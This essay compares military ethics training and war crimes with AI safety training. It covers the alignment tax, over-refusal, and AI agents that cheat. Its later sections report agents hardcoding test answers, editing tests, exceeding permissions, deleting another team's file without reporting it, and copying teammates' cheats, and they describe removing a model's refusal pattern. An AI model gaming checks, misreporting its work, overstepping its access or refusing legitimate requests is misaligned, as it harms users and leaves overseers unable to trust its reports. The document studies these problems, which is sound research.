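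Units whose leaders called protecting civilians the right thing to do, or part of being an American soldier, gave it much higher priority. The link remained strong after Bell controlled for unit discipline, morale, enemy threat and other factors. But each veteran rated both his leader and his unit, and one who admired his lieutenant would probably rate both favourably. Bell writes that ethics training can improve soldiers' tactical discipline and operational capabilities. He may be right, but he did not measure whether the units suffered fewer losses or completed more missions.

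### Rules or identity

Leaders who appeal to what it means to be an American soldier are going against advice the ICRC once gave. Its report *The Roots of Behaviour in War* (2004) recommended treating the law of war as a legal and political matter rather than a moral one. Trew (2025), in *This is who we are*, explains that the ICRC wanted to stop soldiers from treating the law as relative to their own values. The ICRC also thought it a mistake to regard a person carrying a weapon as "morally autonomous".

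The 2004 study used psychological research into obedience and conformity, along with surveys and interviews with people in countries at war. Many fighters knew and accepted the rules but broke them because they followed their group or their superiors and found excuses for what they did. If soldiers behave this way, clear orders and reliable punishment should work better than appeals to conscience.

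By 2018 the ICRC had changed its mind. *The Roots of Restraint in War* concluded that restraint lasts longer when soldiers make it part of their identity and think "it is not who we are" as well as "it is against the law". The study drew on research into the Australian and Philippine armies and armed groups in Colombia, Mali and South Sudan. It found that comrades, leaders and communities influenced fighters' ideas of proper conduct.

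Neither study randomly assigned some soldiers to learn rules and others to learn values, so they cannot show which works better. The studies give different advice, but both found that soldiers take their standards from the people around them. The legal scholar Dale Stephens, whom Trew quotes, made a good objection to the 2004 advice. He argued that many rules in the law of war are vague, so soldiers cannot apply them without some values of their own. For example, a memorized rule is not enough for a soldier who has to judge whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive.

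Making restraint part of a group's identity also carries a risk, because a small unit may develop an identity that conflicts with the rest of the army's.

### The Brereton inquiry

In November 2020 Australia published the findings of an inquiry into the conduct of its special forces in Afghanistan from 2005 to 2016. Paul Brereton, a judge and army reserve general, led the inquiry. He found credible information that special forces soldiers had unlawfully killed 39 prisoners, civilians or others who were not fighting, in 23 incidents, and that 25 soldiers had taken part in or helped with the killings. His findings are not criminal convictions.

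According to Trew, the report recorded no suggestion that anyone involved had thought the killings were legal, so ignorance of the law was not the cause. Some junior soldiers had shot prisoners on their patrol commanders' orders to get their first kill, a practice known as "blooding".

Some soldiers carried "throwdowns", which were pistols, radios or grenades that they placed beside bodies before taking photographs. Brereton thought the practice had probably begun as a way to avoid questions when a person they had lawfully shot turned out to be unarmed. Soldiers later used it to conceal murder.

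Many in the special forces believed that the rules of engagement and the rules on prisoners made their missions harder and put them in danger. They came to see these as "wrong rules" and looked for ways around them. Other coalition troops had similar complaints about the 2009 order to limit fire. Trew uses the term *deviant cohesion* to describe a group whose members stay loyal to one another by breaking the larger organization's rules, usually because they think their mission requires it. Analysts could rate such a unit highly on battlefield performance, since they count cohesion as a strength.

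After the report, the Australian army disbanded a squadron of its Special Air Service Regiment and began proceedings that could lead to the dismissal of 13 soldiers. These were serious losses for a small elite force. Because they came from exposing and punishing the crimes, a critic of constraint could argue that the army weakened itself. This argument assumes that the army could have kept the killings secret indefinitely, which is hard in a democracy with a free press and soldiers who disapprove of the crimes.

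The false reports did more direct harm to capability. A commander who sees a photograph of a dead man beside a pistol will conclude that the raid killed an insurgent. If the man was a farmer, the report misleads the commander about where the enemy is and which methods work. The US Ninth Division in Vietnam had the same problem when soldiers reported dead civilians as guerrillas.

The case is less clear evidence that tolerating crimes destroys discipline. The history of throwdowns suggests that one tolerated lie made worse crimes easier, much as some AI models that learn to cheat go on to misbehave in other ways. Consistent with this, Wilk and colleagues found that soldiers who witnessed atrocities were more likely to behave unethically. But Trew notes that discipline had generally deteriorated before the worst offences, so poor discipline may have been a cause of the crimes as well as a result.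 Brereton also investigated a force already under suspicion and did not compare it with units that tolerated small lies without going on to murder.

The case also does not show that armies should enforce every rule strictly. Trew accepts that some flexibility can help junior leaders keep control of their units, and MHAT IV found that troops in Iraq resented peacetime rules on matters such as uniforms. A sergeant can overlook a minor breach, such as an untidy uniform, without implying that he would tolerate a serious crime such as murder.

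Some violations have little to do with values. Trew describes how an American aircraft destroyed a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed at least 30 people after its crew mistook the hospital for a building that insurgents reportedly held. Investigators blamed faulty equipment, failures to follow procedure and the decision to send an inexperienced crew on a mission beyond its ability. A more skilled crew would have been more likely to find the right building and spare the hospital, so greater skill could have made the army both more restrained and more capable.

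### Moral injury

Soldiers who do wrong in war may also suffer psychologically for it. *Moral injury* is lasting distress from having done, witnessed or failed to prevent something that one believes was wrong. It can occur with PTSD, but it centers more on guilt and shame than on fear.

Among American soldiers returning from Iraq, 40% reported killing someone or being responsible for a killing. Those who did had more symptoms of PTSD and more trouble with anger, alcohol and relationships than soldiers who had seen similar combat but had not killed. Most of these killings were presumably lawful, so the comparison does not show how much worse the effects are when a soldier believes the killing was a crime.

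The Department of Defense used a similar idea in 2008 to explain why misconduct and mental health problems go together. It doubted that mental illness caused the misconduct and thought it more likely that soldiers sometimes did things in combat that later made them feel guilty or depressed. Warner and colleagues' results are consistent with that doubt. Soldiers with PTSD had about four times the odds of having mistreated civilians, but the difference disappeared after the researchers accounted for combat and other factors. However, only 28 soldiers in that analysis had mistreated anyone, so the analysis could easily have missed a moderate effect.

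If abuse does lead to lasting distress, an army that prevents it may keep more of its soldiers fit to serve. It may also prevent further abuse, since angry soldiers are more likely to mistreat civilians. But ethics training could make moral injury worse for some soldiers, because stricter standards give them more to feel guilty about when they fall short.

An essay in Military Review (2015) describes a situation that leaves a soldier no good choice. He is driving supplies, and his commander has told him not to stop for anything, even children in the road. The enemy puts children there because it expects soldiers' moral sense to make them stop. If he brakes, his comrades may die in an ambush, and if he drives on, he may have to live with having killed a child.

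Ethics training may help soldiers a little. Before the course in Iraq, 30% of soldiers said they had faced an ethical situation in which they did not know what to do, compared with 11% afterwards. But the share with signs of PTSD or depression was 18% before and 22% after, a difference that could be due to chance. Because the surveys were anonymous, the researchers could not track individual soldiers to see whether the training prevented distress after they returned home.

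## Language models: what safety training costs in test scores

Nobody measured how ethics training changed the way soldiers fought. But researchers can test two copies of a language model, only one of which has had safety training, and compare their scores. The results range from losing half the original score to a small gain. The training method seems to explain most of this variation, and the values being taught much less.

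### How training can erase a skill

A language model's billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, determine what word it is likely to produce next. Training on text first sets these numbers, and *post-training* then adjusts them to make the model helpful, safe and better at particular tasks. In supervised fine-tuning, developers show the model good answers and make those answers more probable. In preference training, they show it pairs of answers and make the better one more probable relative to the worse one. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more probable.

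A typical set of safety examples consists of harmful questions and polite refusals. The training procedure uses them to calculate how to change each parameter so that refusals become more probable. Some of the same parameters also help with algebra, which the examples don't cover, so the change may make the model worse at it. Researchers call this *catastrophic forgetting*. A model can lose a skill it already had in this way, unlike a Marine recruit, who misses an hour of shooting practice to attend an ethics class but does not forget how to shoot.

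Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, treat this interference as one important source of the alignment tax. They accept other sources, including poorly chosen data, overly broad refusals, and tests whose scores shift for trivial reasons.

### The formula and what it leaves out

The usual measure of the alignment tax is a subtraction:

alignment tax = score before safety training − score after safety training

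If a model solves 70% of a set of maths problems before safety training and 66% afterwards, the tax is 4 points. A negative tax means the model improved. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, count any improvement as zero, so their version never shows a gain.

The formula leaves out the computing power that safety training uses and the delay it may cause to a model's release, because neither appears in a test score. Safety training can also cause *over-refusal*, where the model declines a legitimate request, such as a question about how to kill a frozen computer program. A maths test will seldom reveal this, because an algebra problem gives the model nothing to refuse. A model with no alignment tax by the formula could therefore still be frustrating to use.

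The formula also does not measure what the training achieved. Whether a tax of 2 points is worthwhile depends on how many harmful answers the training prevented.

### Early results

*Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) credits Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) with the first study of the alignment tax. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, they found that mild measures, such as putting examples of good answers at the start of a conversation, did not make large models perform worse.

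Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) described InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT, in *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback*. Training on people's preferences lowered the model's scores on several public tests, including reading comprehension and translation. Mixing pre-training text into this training recovered much but not all of the loss.

In the same year, Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the effect depended on model size. Small models did worse on many tests after the training. Models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters did better on tests that gave them no worked examples, and about as well as before on tests that did. The models in these studies were much weaker than current ones, but the studies already showed that lost performance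 could be partly recovered and that the effect varied between models.

### A thousand refusals

In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) report the largest recent loss in test scores. They studied *reasoning models*, which write out their reasoning at length before they answer. Their main model, s1.1-32B, has 32 billion parameters. Its developers made it by training an ordinary Qwen model, from the Chinese company Alibaba, to reason.

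Huang and colleagues trained s1.1-32B for five passes over 1,000 harmful questions paired with refusals. One version of the training data had the same short line of thought before every refusal, while the other had a long chain of reasoning before each one.

| Percentage of answers | Competition maths correct | Graduate-level science correct | General maths correct | Average correct | Harmful questions answered harmfully |
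|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen model | 16.67 | 40.40 | 65.20 | 40.76 | 16.70 |
| After reasoning training | 40.00 | 58.59 | 91.60 | 63.40 | 60.40 |
| Then trained on short refusals | 13.33 | 35.35 | 48.80 | 32.49 | 0.80 |
| Then trained on reasoned refusals | 30.00 | 51.52 | 87.40 | 56.31 | 30.80 |

With short refusals, the tax is 63.40 − 32.49 = 30.91 points. The model gave almost no harmful answers, but it did worse on these tests than the Qwen model had before its reasoning training. With reasoned refusals, the tax is only 7.09 points, but the model still gave harmful answers to almost a third of the harmful questions. Some of these differences are imprecise. For example, the competition test has only 30 problems, so the fall from 40% to 30% is a difference of three problems.

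The short refusals probably did so much damage because they trained the model to stop reasoning early, on maths problems as well as on harmful questions. But length may not be the whole explanation. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* cites another study in which shorter reasoning in the safety examples gave a better balance between safety and skill. Repeating the same thought in a thousand examples may do more harm than keeping the reasoning brief.

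Two other reasoning models built on the same Qwen model gave different results. After training on reasoned refusals, DeepSeek32B scored only 1 point lower on the science test, but its rate of harmful answers fell only from 50.7% to 42.1%. Huang and colleagues suggest that the drop in score was small because a related DeepSeek model had written the reasoning, so the examples resembled what DeepSeek32B would have written itself. The other model, LIMO32B, scored 8 points lower after training on the same examples. Its rate of harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5% to 30.5%, so the drop in its score is unlikely to be the result of learning an ethical value.

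Huang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off seems unavoidable when developers train a model to reason first and to be safe afterwards. They tested only one training method and two sets of examples, neither of which included any maths to maintain the model's skills, and this is thin evidence for such a broad conclusion. The training on short refusals took about ten minutes on eight processors. The result shows how easily a careless procedure can ruin a model, but a developer with more time and better data need not lose as much capability.

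### Steering around existing skills

Sun, Zhang and colleagues tried to prevent the damage by changing how the safety examples alter the model. Their method, *orthogonal gradient projection*, first uses a small set of general questions to find the directions in which a change to the parameters would affect general skills. It then removes the part of each safety update that lies along those directions. With one such direction, the rule is:

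corrected update = g − (g · u)u

Here g is the update computed from the safety examples, u is the sensitive direction, scaled to length 1, and g · u measures how far the update goes in that direction.

Suppose a model has only two parameters. Training on the safety examples would raise the first by 3 and the second by 4, so g = (3, 4). Judging by the general questions, only the first parameter matters for general skills, so u = (1, 0). Then g · u = 3, and the corrected update is (3, 4) − 3 × (1, 0) = (0, 4), which leaves the first parameter unchanged. The correction also makes the model learn safety more slowly. For a small step, progress on safety is proportional to the dot product of the original update and the step taken, which falls from 25 to 16.

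A real model has billions of parameters, so training can usually change it in many ways that avoid the few sensitive directions. But the calculation is accurate only for small changes, and the sensitive directions shift as the model changes, so Sun, Zhang and colleagues recalculated them every few steps. The table shows their results for a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters after supervised fine-tuning and preference training on safety data.

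| Score | Before | Ordinary safety training | With projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing harmful requests | 44.83 | 95.53 | 97.14 |
| Following precise instructions | 64.33 | 51.94 | 63.96 |
| Language tasks with deliberately altered wording | 77.55 | 66.92 | 72.35 |
| Graduate-level science | 34.18 | 30.98 | 31.31 |
| General knowledge | 73.50 | 72.14 | 70.64 |

Ordinary safety training lowered the model's instruction-following score by 12.39 points. With projection, the score fell by only 0.37 points and the model refused harmful requests slightly more often, so nearly all of the original loss came from the ordinary training method. But the general knowledge score fell further with projection than without it.

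Projection also recovered less of the lost capability in a Llama model from Meta with 8 billion parameters. The model's score for following instructions fell from 67.28 to 43.25 with ordinary training and to 57.67 with projection. Projection also left the model less safe than ordinary training did on two of the four safety tests, though the difference was clear on only one of them.

Sun, Zhang and colleagues report an "average gain" that rises from 33.98% to 42.74% for the Qwen model. This figure combines safety scores with skill scores, so readers can't tell from it whether safety training still lowers skill scores, and the researchers advise looking at the separate tests. The method also protects only the skills its designers chose to cover in the reference questions. The model's score on short factual questions fell from 3.33% to 1.94% when the reference questions covered helpfulness alone,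 but only to 3.17% when they covered truthfulness alone.

Alignment can also add training time, even when test scores don't change. One round of fine-tuning took 1 hour 49 minutes without projection and 2 hours 56 minutes with it. The older remedy, mixing in 10,000 general examples, took 4 hours 5 minutes.

SAVeR² applies a similar idea to reasoning models, but removes only the part of a safety update that would make reasoning worse and keeps any part that would improve it. It also rewards the model for judging a request's intent and for offering safe, useful advice when it refuses. Sun, Liu and colleagues report better safety, less over-refusal and no loss of general reasoning in models with 1.5 billion to 671 billion parameters.

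This is good evidence against the idea that reasoning models must lose skill when they become safe. But the method also trains the model on maths and coding problems, so if its score is unchanged, that practice may have made up for some damage from the safety training. A fairer test would compare the model with a copy that had the same practice but no safety training. Sun, Liu and colleagues use that comparison in their mathematical definition of the tax of a single training step, but they define the total tax by comparing the finished model with the original.

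### The same training, two models

Even when the training data and method are the same, two models can respond in opposite ways. Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Realignment of Language Models*, built a model whose alignment they could turn up or down with a setting called λ (lambda). They first trained a Qwen model and a Llama model on ordinary conversations. Then they trained each on an AI system's preferences for helpful, honest and harmless answers. To choose each next word, the adjustable model combines the scores that its two versions give to every possible word:

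combined score = λ × (score after preference training) + (1 − λ) × (score before it)

At λ = 0, the model behaves as it did before preference training, and at λ = 1 it behaves as it does after it. At λ = 2, the formula doubles the change. If training raised a word's score from 1 to 3, the combined score is 2 × 3 − 1 × 1 = 5, an increase of 4 instead of 2.

| Setting | Qwen: school maths | Llama: school maths | Qwen: truthfulness | Llama: truthfulness |
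|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0 | 82.22 | 57.01 | 56.37 | 54.29 |
| λ = 1 | 72.71 | 60.65 | 58.44 | 56.90 |
| λ = 2 | 65.50 | 54.74 | 61.05 | 61.07 |

At the strength that Zhu and colleagues trained, the Qwen model's maths score fell by 9.51 points and the Llama model's rose by 3.64. Between λ = 0 and λ = 2, an artificial setting stronger than anything the training produced, both scores fell, Qwen's by 16.72 points (from 82.22 to 65.50) and Llama's by 2.27 (from 57.01 to 54.74). Comparing only those two settings would wrongly suggest that the safety training lowered both models' scores.

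Truthfulness, which the test measures by whether a model repeats common misconceptions, rose in both models at every step, as expected, because the preferences rewarded honesty among other things. Whether alignment made the Qwen model more or less capable therefore depends on whether its user needs arithmetic or accurate answers about common misconceptions.

Zhu and colleagues do not explain why the two models differ. The Qwen model started 25 points higher in maths, so its score may have had more room to fall. Or the training may have changed how the models laid out their answers, and an automatic marking program can miss a correct number in an unexpected place.

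They did find the cause of a different loss. As they raised λ from 0 to 2, the Qwen model got better at answering the first question in a conversation but worse at the second, where its score fell from 7.01 to 5.58 out of 10. In one conversation, an aligned model solved a puzzle about which executive drove which car. When the user then asked for the car colours in order from last to first, it ignored the puzzle and listed colours by how fashionable they had been.

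The preference data contained only conversations with a single question, and Zhu and colleagues suspected that this had caused the loss. They trained the model further on longer conversations before the preference training. Its score for second answers then rose from 7.20 at λ = 0 to 7.39 at λ = 1, and fell only to 7.06 at λ = 2. The loss had come from the lack of longer conversations in the data, not from honesty or harmlessness.

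### Teaching values before post-training

If later training can disturb earlier skills, developers might do better to teach values alongside everything else. Tice, Radmard and colleagues tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) by training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. One model learned from 500 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of ordinary web text. Another learned from the same text plus invented documents (about 1%), such as news articles and stories, in which AI systems behaved well in difficult situations.

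The researchers then gave each model a situation and two possible actions, one of which served the AI system's own power or survival. In one question, the model had to decide whether to make its successor loyal to the developers' goals or to its own. The ordinary model chose the misaligned action 45% of the time, and the model that had read the invented documents chose it 9% of the time. On topics the documents had not covered, the figures were 40% and 6%.

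The difference persisted after standard post-training. When a prompt also told the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the other model. The average score on seven common capability tests fell by at most 4 points.

The comparison isolates the effect of the added documents unusually well, because the two models differ in little else. But choosing the right option in a two-way question is easier than behaving well over a long task, and 4 points is still a loss, though it may partly reflect chance. Each training run took about 20,000 hours of processor time, so Tice and colleagues could not repeat the runs many times to measure how much scores vary between identical ones. They also found that adding the documents only in the last tenth of the initial training gave most of the benefit, so trying the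 method on an existing model takes much less computation.

### Over-refusal and answers that hold back

Tests of over-refusal use requests that sound dangerous but are harmless. In *QA-LIGN*, Dineen, RRV and colleagues (2025) used 200 such requests to check a training method that grades each answer on 167 questions, such as whether it contains slurs or is factually correct.

Many methods give each answer a single overall score. A model can then learn that refusing everything avoids low scores, or that being very helpful can make up for being harmful. Dineen and colleagues instead gave each answer the lower of its harmlessness score and its average score for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. An answer that scores 1 for helpfulness, 1 for honesty and −1 for harmlessness averages 0.33 but receives −1.

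The experiment started from an "uncensored" Llama model, which someone had trained to comply with almost any request. It refused about 5% of the harmless requests. The safety training being tested lowered that to 0.67%, while standard preference training produced rates of 4.8% and, when it ran eight times as long, 6.5%. The test had only 200 requests, so 0.67% is between one and two refusals.

The model's score on school maths also rose by 4.09%. This apparent negative alignment tax may be due to the choice of starting point, a model whose safeguards had been removed. Removing them may also have damaged the model's maths, and later training may have repaired the damage. Consistent with this, the longer run of standard preference training, which taught the model to imitate Meta's official version, raised the score by almost exactly the same amount.

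The model also remained fairly unsafe. About 52% of the attempts to trick it in one collection still succeeded. The method also takes a lot of computation, because another model has to answer all 167 questions about every response. With five responses to each of 16 prompts, a single update requires 167 × 5 × 16 = 13,360 queries.

Counting refusals also misses cases where a model complies but gives less help than it could. Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Who Pays More for Safety?*, asked an AI judge to compare answers from a safety-trained model with answers from a version without its safeguards. They measure the helpfulness lost to safety as the share of comparisons that the version without safeguards wins. If the two were equally helpful, that share would be 50%, or less if the judge declares ties.

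No developer had released the unaligned versions, so Yoon and colleagues made them by removing the pattern in each model's internal calculations most closely linked to refusal. They compared four open models in six languages, using only requests that sounded sensitive but were safe.

On the hardest set of requests, refusals accounted for most of the safety-trained models' disadvantage. On the other two sets, they refused barely more often than the versions without safeguards, yet the judge preferred the answers from the versions without safeguards. When both versions complied, the most common reason for this preference was that the safety-trained model gave fewer practical steps or covered less of the subject. Native speakers of English, Korean and Chinese agreed with the judge about which answer was better 88% to 93% of the time when neither called a tie.

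The loss of helpfulness also varied by language. For two of the four models, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3, users of the other languages generally lost more than English speakers and often got less protection too. The pattern reversed in the newer Qwen3, where the version without safeguards won 57.4% of the English comparisons but only 44.1% of the Arabic ones. The loss was small mainly where the safeguards failed to activate, so Arabic speakers were not better off. An alignment tax is therefore hard to interpret without a measure of the safety that came with it.

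Removing one pattern might have damaged the models in other ways, so Yoon and colleagues also trained two small Qwen3 models on 80,000 examples each. The models differed only in whether 20,000 of those examples were English safety data or ordinary instructions. The loss in test scores was again largest in English, at 57.9%, and averaged 41.6% in the other languages. This supports the method, although English-only safety training would probably affect English most anyway.

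### Costs of the value and costs of the method

A rule narrows the available choices, but it lowers the best achievable result only if it forbids the best action. A maths test contains no harmful answers, so a rule against harmful answers forbids nothing that would earn marks. If a model's maths score falls after safety training, the cause must be how the model learned the rule, rather than the rule itself. The main exception is a small model with little spare capacity, which may have to give up some other skill to learn anything new, whether that is a safety rule or a foreign language.

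Values themselves make a model less helpful when a request is harmful or when the model cannot tell whether it is. A nurse and a poisoner may ask the same question about the lethal dose of a drug. A model given only the question must either answer both or refuse both, however well its developers trained it. Coalition troops in Afghanistan had the same problem when they could not tell whether a compound contained civilians. Better information reduces the problem but seldom removes it.

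People also disagree about which requests are harmful. Huang and colleagues' examples of harmful questions include one asking what "the f word" is in Spanish. A parent may be glad if the model refuses, but a translator will count the refusal as a failure.

Most of the measured losses are on tests of maths, science and following instructions, where the value forbids nothing, so most of them come from the training method rather than the value itself. Sun, Zhang and colleagues' work on a Qwen model supports this. Applying the same safety data in a different way recovered almost all of the loss in following instructions. Confining the training to a small set of added parameters, a common way to save memory, multiplied the loss and lowered the score to 29.39.

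Two surveys differ somewhat on how completely such repairs work. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models*, reviewed work up to June 2025 and found that the available fixes still left a slight loss. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), in *EvalSafetyGap*, reviewed 373 studies and concluded that the evidence does not justify assuming a loss is unavoidable. Both can be right, because future methods might avoid the small loss found in most experiments so far.

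### How far the results apply to frontier systems

Most of these experiments used open models with between 7 billion and 72 billion parameters, because researchers can retrain them and alter their internal workings. The most capable commercial systems are closed, and their developers rarely publish test scores for the versions that existed before safety training, so outsiders cannot compare scores before and after it.

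Bai and colleagues' finding suggests that larger models should lose less, but newer evidence on size is mixed. Sun, Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen models of three sizes on the same safety data. With preference training, the loss in following instructions shrank from 6.5 points in the model with 0.5 billion parameters to 2.2 points with 3 billion and 1.1 points with 7 billion. With supervised fine-tuning, the losses were 5.4, 3.3 and 7.0 points, so they did not shrink steadily with size. Huang and colleagues' model, with 32 billion parameters, lost more than any of these, so a large model can still lose a lot from bad training.

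Sun, Zhang and colleagues define the tax relative to a model that has had only its initial training, but they ran their experiments on released models that already had some safety training. They therefore measured how much additional safety training lowers test scores. The first round may have lowered them by a larger or smaller amount.

The largest drops in test scores are probably the least relevant to frontier systems, because no major developer would finish a model by training it only on 1,000 refusals. Developers mix safety examples with large amounts of other material, test the model on many skills and try again if a score drops. Frontier systems are more likely to refuse safe requests or give answers that withhold information, because these problems depend on where a developer draws the line between safe and unsafe requests, and frontier developers have to draw it too.

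Small drops in test scores from safety training are hard to detect, even with access to the right models. A study that Ulurmak and Kurban cite examined 60 widely used tests and found that the best models' scores were bunched closely together on 29 of them. Another reviewed 445 articles about such tests and found that only 16% used error estimates or statistical tests to compare results. When scores are bunched together, a 1-point difference may come from safety training or just from how the researchers worded the questions.

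Researchers who propose a remedy also have some reason to choose comparisons that make the original problem look large and their solution look complete. Frontier developers could provide the most useful new evidence by publishing scores from before and after safety training, along with rates of over-refusal and the amount of harm the training prevented. Even those scores would mostly come from tests in which breaking the rules gains nothing. If an AI agent can earn points by tampering with its own scoring, a value that forbids tampering can lower its score, however well the model has learned that value.

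## AI agents that break rules to finish a task

Developers increasingly use AI models as agents that write software, do research or manage files with little supervision. Agents that follow the rules score lower on tests when the automatic checker is easy to fool. But there is little evidence that they do less real work, and the most capable models of late 2026 were among those that cheated least.

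### How cheating raises a score

Suppose a programmer asks an agent for a function that sorts any list of numbers, and supplies three lists to test it. The agent could write a real sorting procedure, or it could write a function that recognizes those three lists and returns a stored answer for each. The second function would get full marks from a grader that checks only the test results, but it would fail on any other list.

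*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) collects programming problems on which agents can easily cheat in this way or by editing the test files. Hidden tests improved detection only slightly. A second AI model that judged the agents' work was much better at recognizing clear cases.

Agents are especially likely to cheat when they cannot succeed honestly. *When agents prefer hacking to failure* describes how four frontier models handled 24 versions of a simple sorting task, some of them impossible. On the impossible versions, the agents often cheated even when their instructions forbade it, and many acknowledged that they were being dishonest. An agent that obeyed the rule would have failed the tests, but its user would have learned that the task was impossible, which is more useful than a false success.

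Cheating can greatly inflate scores. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) reports that 22 frontier models passed an average of 41.5% of 23 cybersecurity tasks but solved only 26.1% without cheating. Some models' scores were as much as five times too high. By the usual formula for the alignment tax, a rule against cheating would seem to lower these models' capability by 15.4 points. But those points came from tasks the agents hadn't actually solved, and an agent that could not cheat might have solved some of them honestly.

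*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) comes closer to testing what happens when agents can't cheat. It gave 13 frontier models multi-step tasks with natural opportunities for shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step. Closing the loopholes cut the rate of cheating by 5.7 percentage points, or 87.7%, which implies a fall from about 6.5% to 0.8%. The agents' task success did not fall.

This is fairly direct evidence that agents don't need to cheat. But they had cheated in only about one in 15 attempts, so the success rate would have dropped by only about 6 points even if all of those attempts had failed instead. Closing a loophole also differs from training an agent not to use it, because the training might affect other behaviour.

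Thaman also found that models that almost never cheated on the standard tasks cheated more on harder versions. Their training may therefore prevent cheating mainly when they can solve the task honestly. If so, tests on easy tasks will underestimate how much following the rules lowers scores on hard ones.

### Cheating and capability in the same models

In December 2026, Gray Swan, a company that tests the safety of AI systems, launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its results. The tracker includes a test of cheating on ordinary tasks, with the share of runs in which each model cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios.

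In *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, Faisal (2026) uses a definition of cheating that includes fooling the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. Its task looked complete only because it had deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using. That team lost its work, and the agent finished without reporting the deletion.

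Artificial Analysis (2026), another testing company, combines nine tests of coding, science, office work and general knowledge into an Intelligence Index. The table lists some of its scores beside Gray Swan's results.

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating | Intelligence Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% | 62 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% | 57 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% | 65 |
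| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% | 59 |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% | probably 50 or less |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% | probably 50 or less |

Fable's score comes from Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, and the scores for the other three leading models come from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). The last two rows are an inference. When Artificial Analysis introduced the current version of the index in October, OpenAI and Anthropic had the top five models, and the next best scored 50. Grok 4.7 had come out a month earlier, and Gemini 3.8 Flash belongs to an older generation than Google's leading models.

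The two models that cheated in more than half of their runs are therefore probably much less capable than the four that rarely cheated. This is evidence against the idea that an agent needs to break rules to be highly capable. But it doesn't show that honesty makes models more capable. The comparison covers only a few models from a few companies, and a company with more money, computing power and skilled researchers may be able to make its models both more capable and more honest. The same problem arises with rich states, which can afford both restraint and better weapons.

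Among the leading models, index score and cheating rate have no clear relationship. Fable 5.2 has the highest index score but cheated more often than either OpenAI model. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scores 60, about the same as Opus 5.5, and Faisal reports that the Gemini 4 models cheated in 8.0% to 19.5% of runs. A company can evidently build a very capable model that cheats several times as often as its rivals.

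Small differences in Gray Swan's results mean little. A model that always cheated in one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 4%, so a single scenario could account for the gap between the OpenAI and Anthropic models. The error range for Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%. The gap between 4% and 50% is far too large to explain this way.

Index scores could be too high if agents cheated on the underlying tests. NIST, the US standards agency, points out that one popular coding test asks agents to fix old bugs that programmers have fixed in newer versions of the software, so an agent can look up the answer. Artificial Analysis makes cheating harder by using private questions or answers for 60% of its index. Any remaining cheating probably inflates the scores of the models that cheat most, which would make the real gap in capability larger than the table suggests.

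Some index scores may also hide particular strengths. According to SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.7* (2026), Grok 4.7 beat Anthropic's earlier Fable 5.1 by 19.6% to 6.7% on a test of legal work, but lost by 38.0% to 57.9% on a test of long computer tasks. Grok 4.7 does not seem weak at everything, although developers choose which tests to publish.

Comparing successive models from one company avoids some of the differences between companies. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test of whether an agent exceeds its permissions when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time when OpenAI ran it without its usual safeguards, and the newer GPT-6 Astra never did. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gave both models 61 on an earlier version of its index and put GPT-6 Astra 2 points ahead on a separate coding index. OpenAI thus eliminated these violations,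 at least on its own test, with no visible loss of capability.

Anthropic's record is similar. Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of Gray Swan's runs and its successor, Opus 5.5, in 4.1%, yet Opus 5.5 ranked first on the Intelligence Index in October. Since companies change many things between models, the newer models might have been even stronger without the extra honesty. Settling that would require comparing two copies of the same model, only one of them trained not to cheat.

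### Whether small violations spread

A developer might decide to tolerate some cheating because most of it does little harm. This would be risky if agents that get away with small violations go on to commit others.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested whether cheating spreads from one agent to another. In 17 experiments, 20,111 agents based on six frontier models worked on tasks and could see a shared record of their teammates' submissions. When the record was empty and the agents knew that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round. Among agents that saw that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% cheated.

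Rejecting the cheat did not reliably stop agents from copying it. Vaid varied only the cheat's label and found that most agents copied it even when it was marked as rejected. In another experiment, 34% still cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat. Cheating also carried over to new work. Among agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a different problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of those that had earlier seen an empty record. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of the agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

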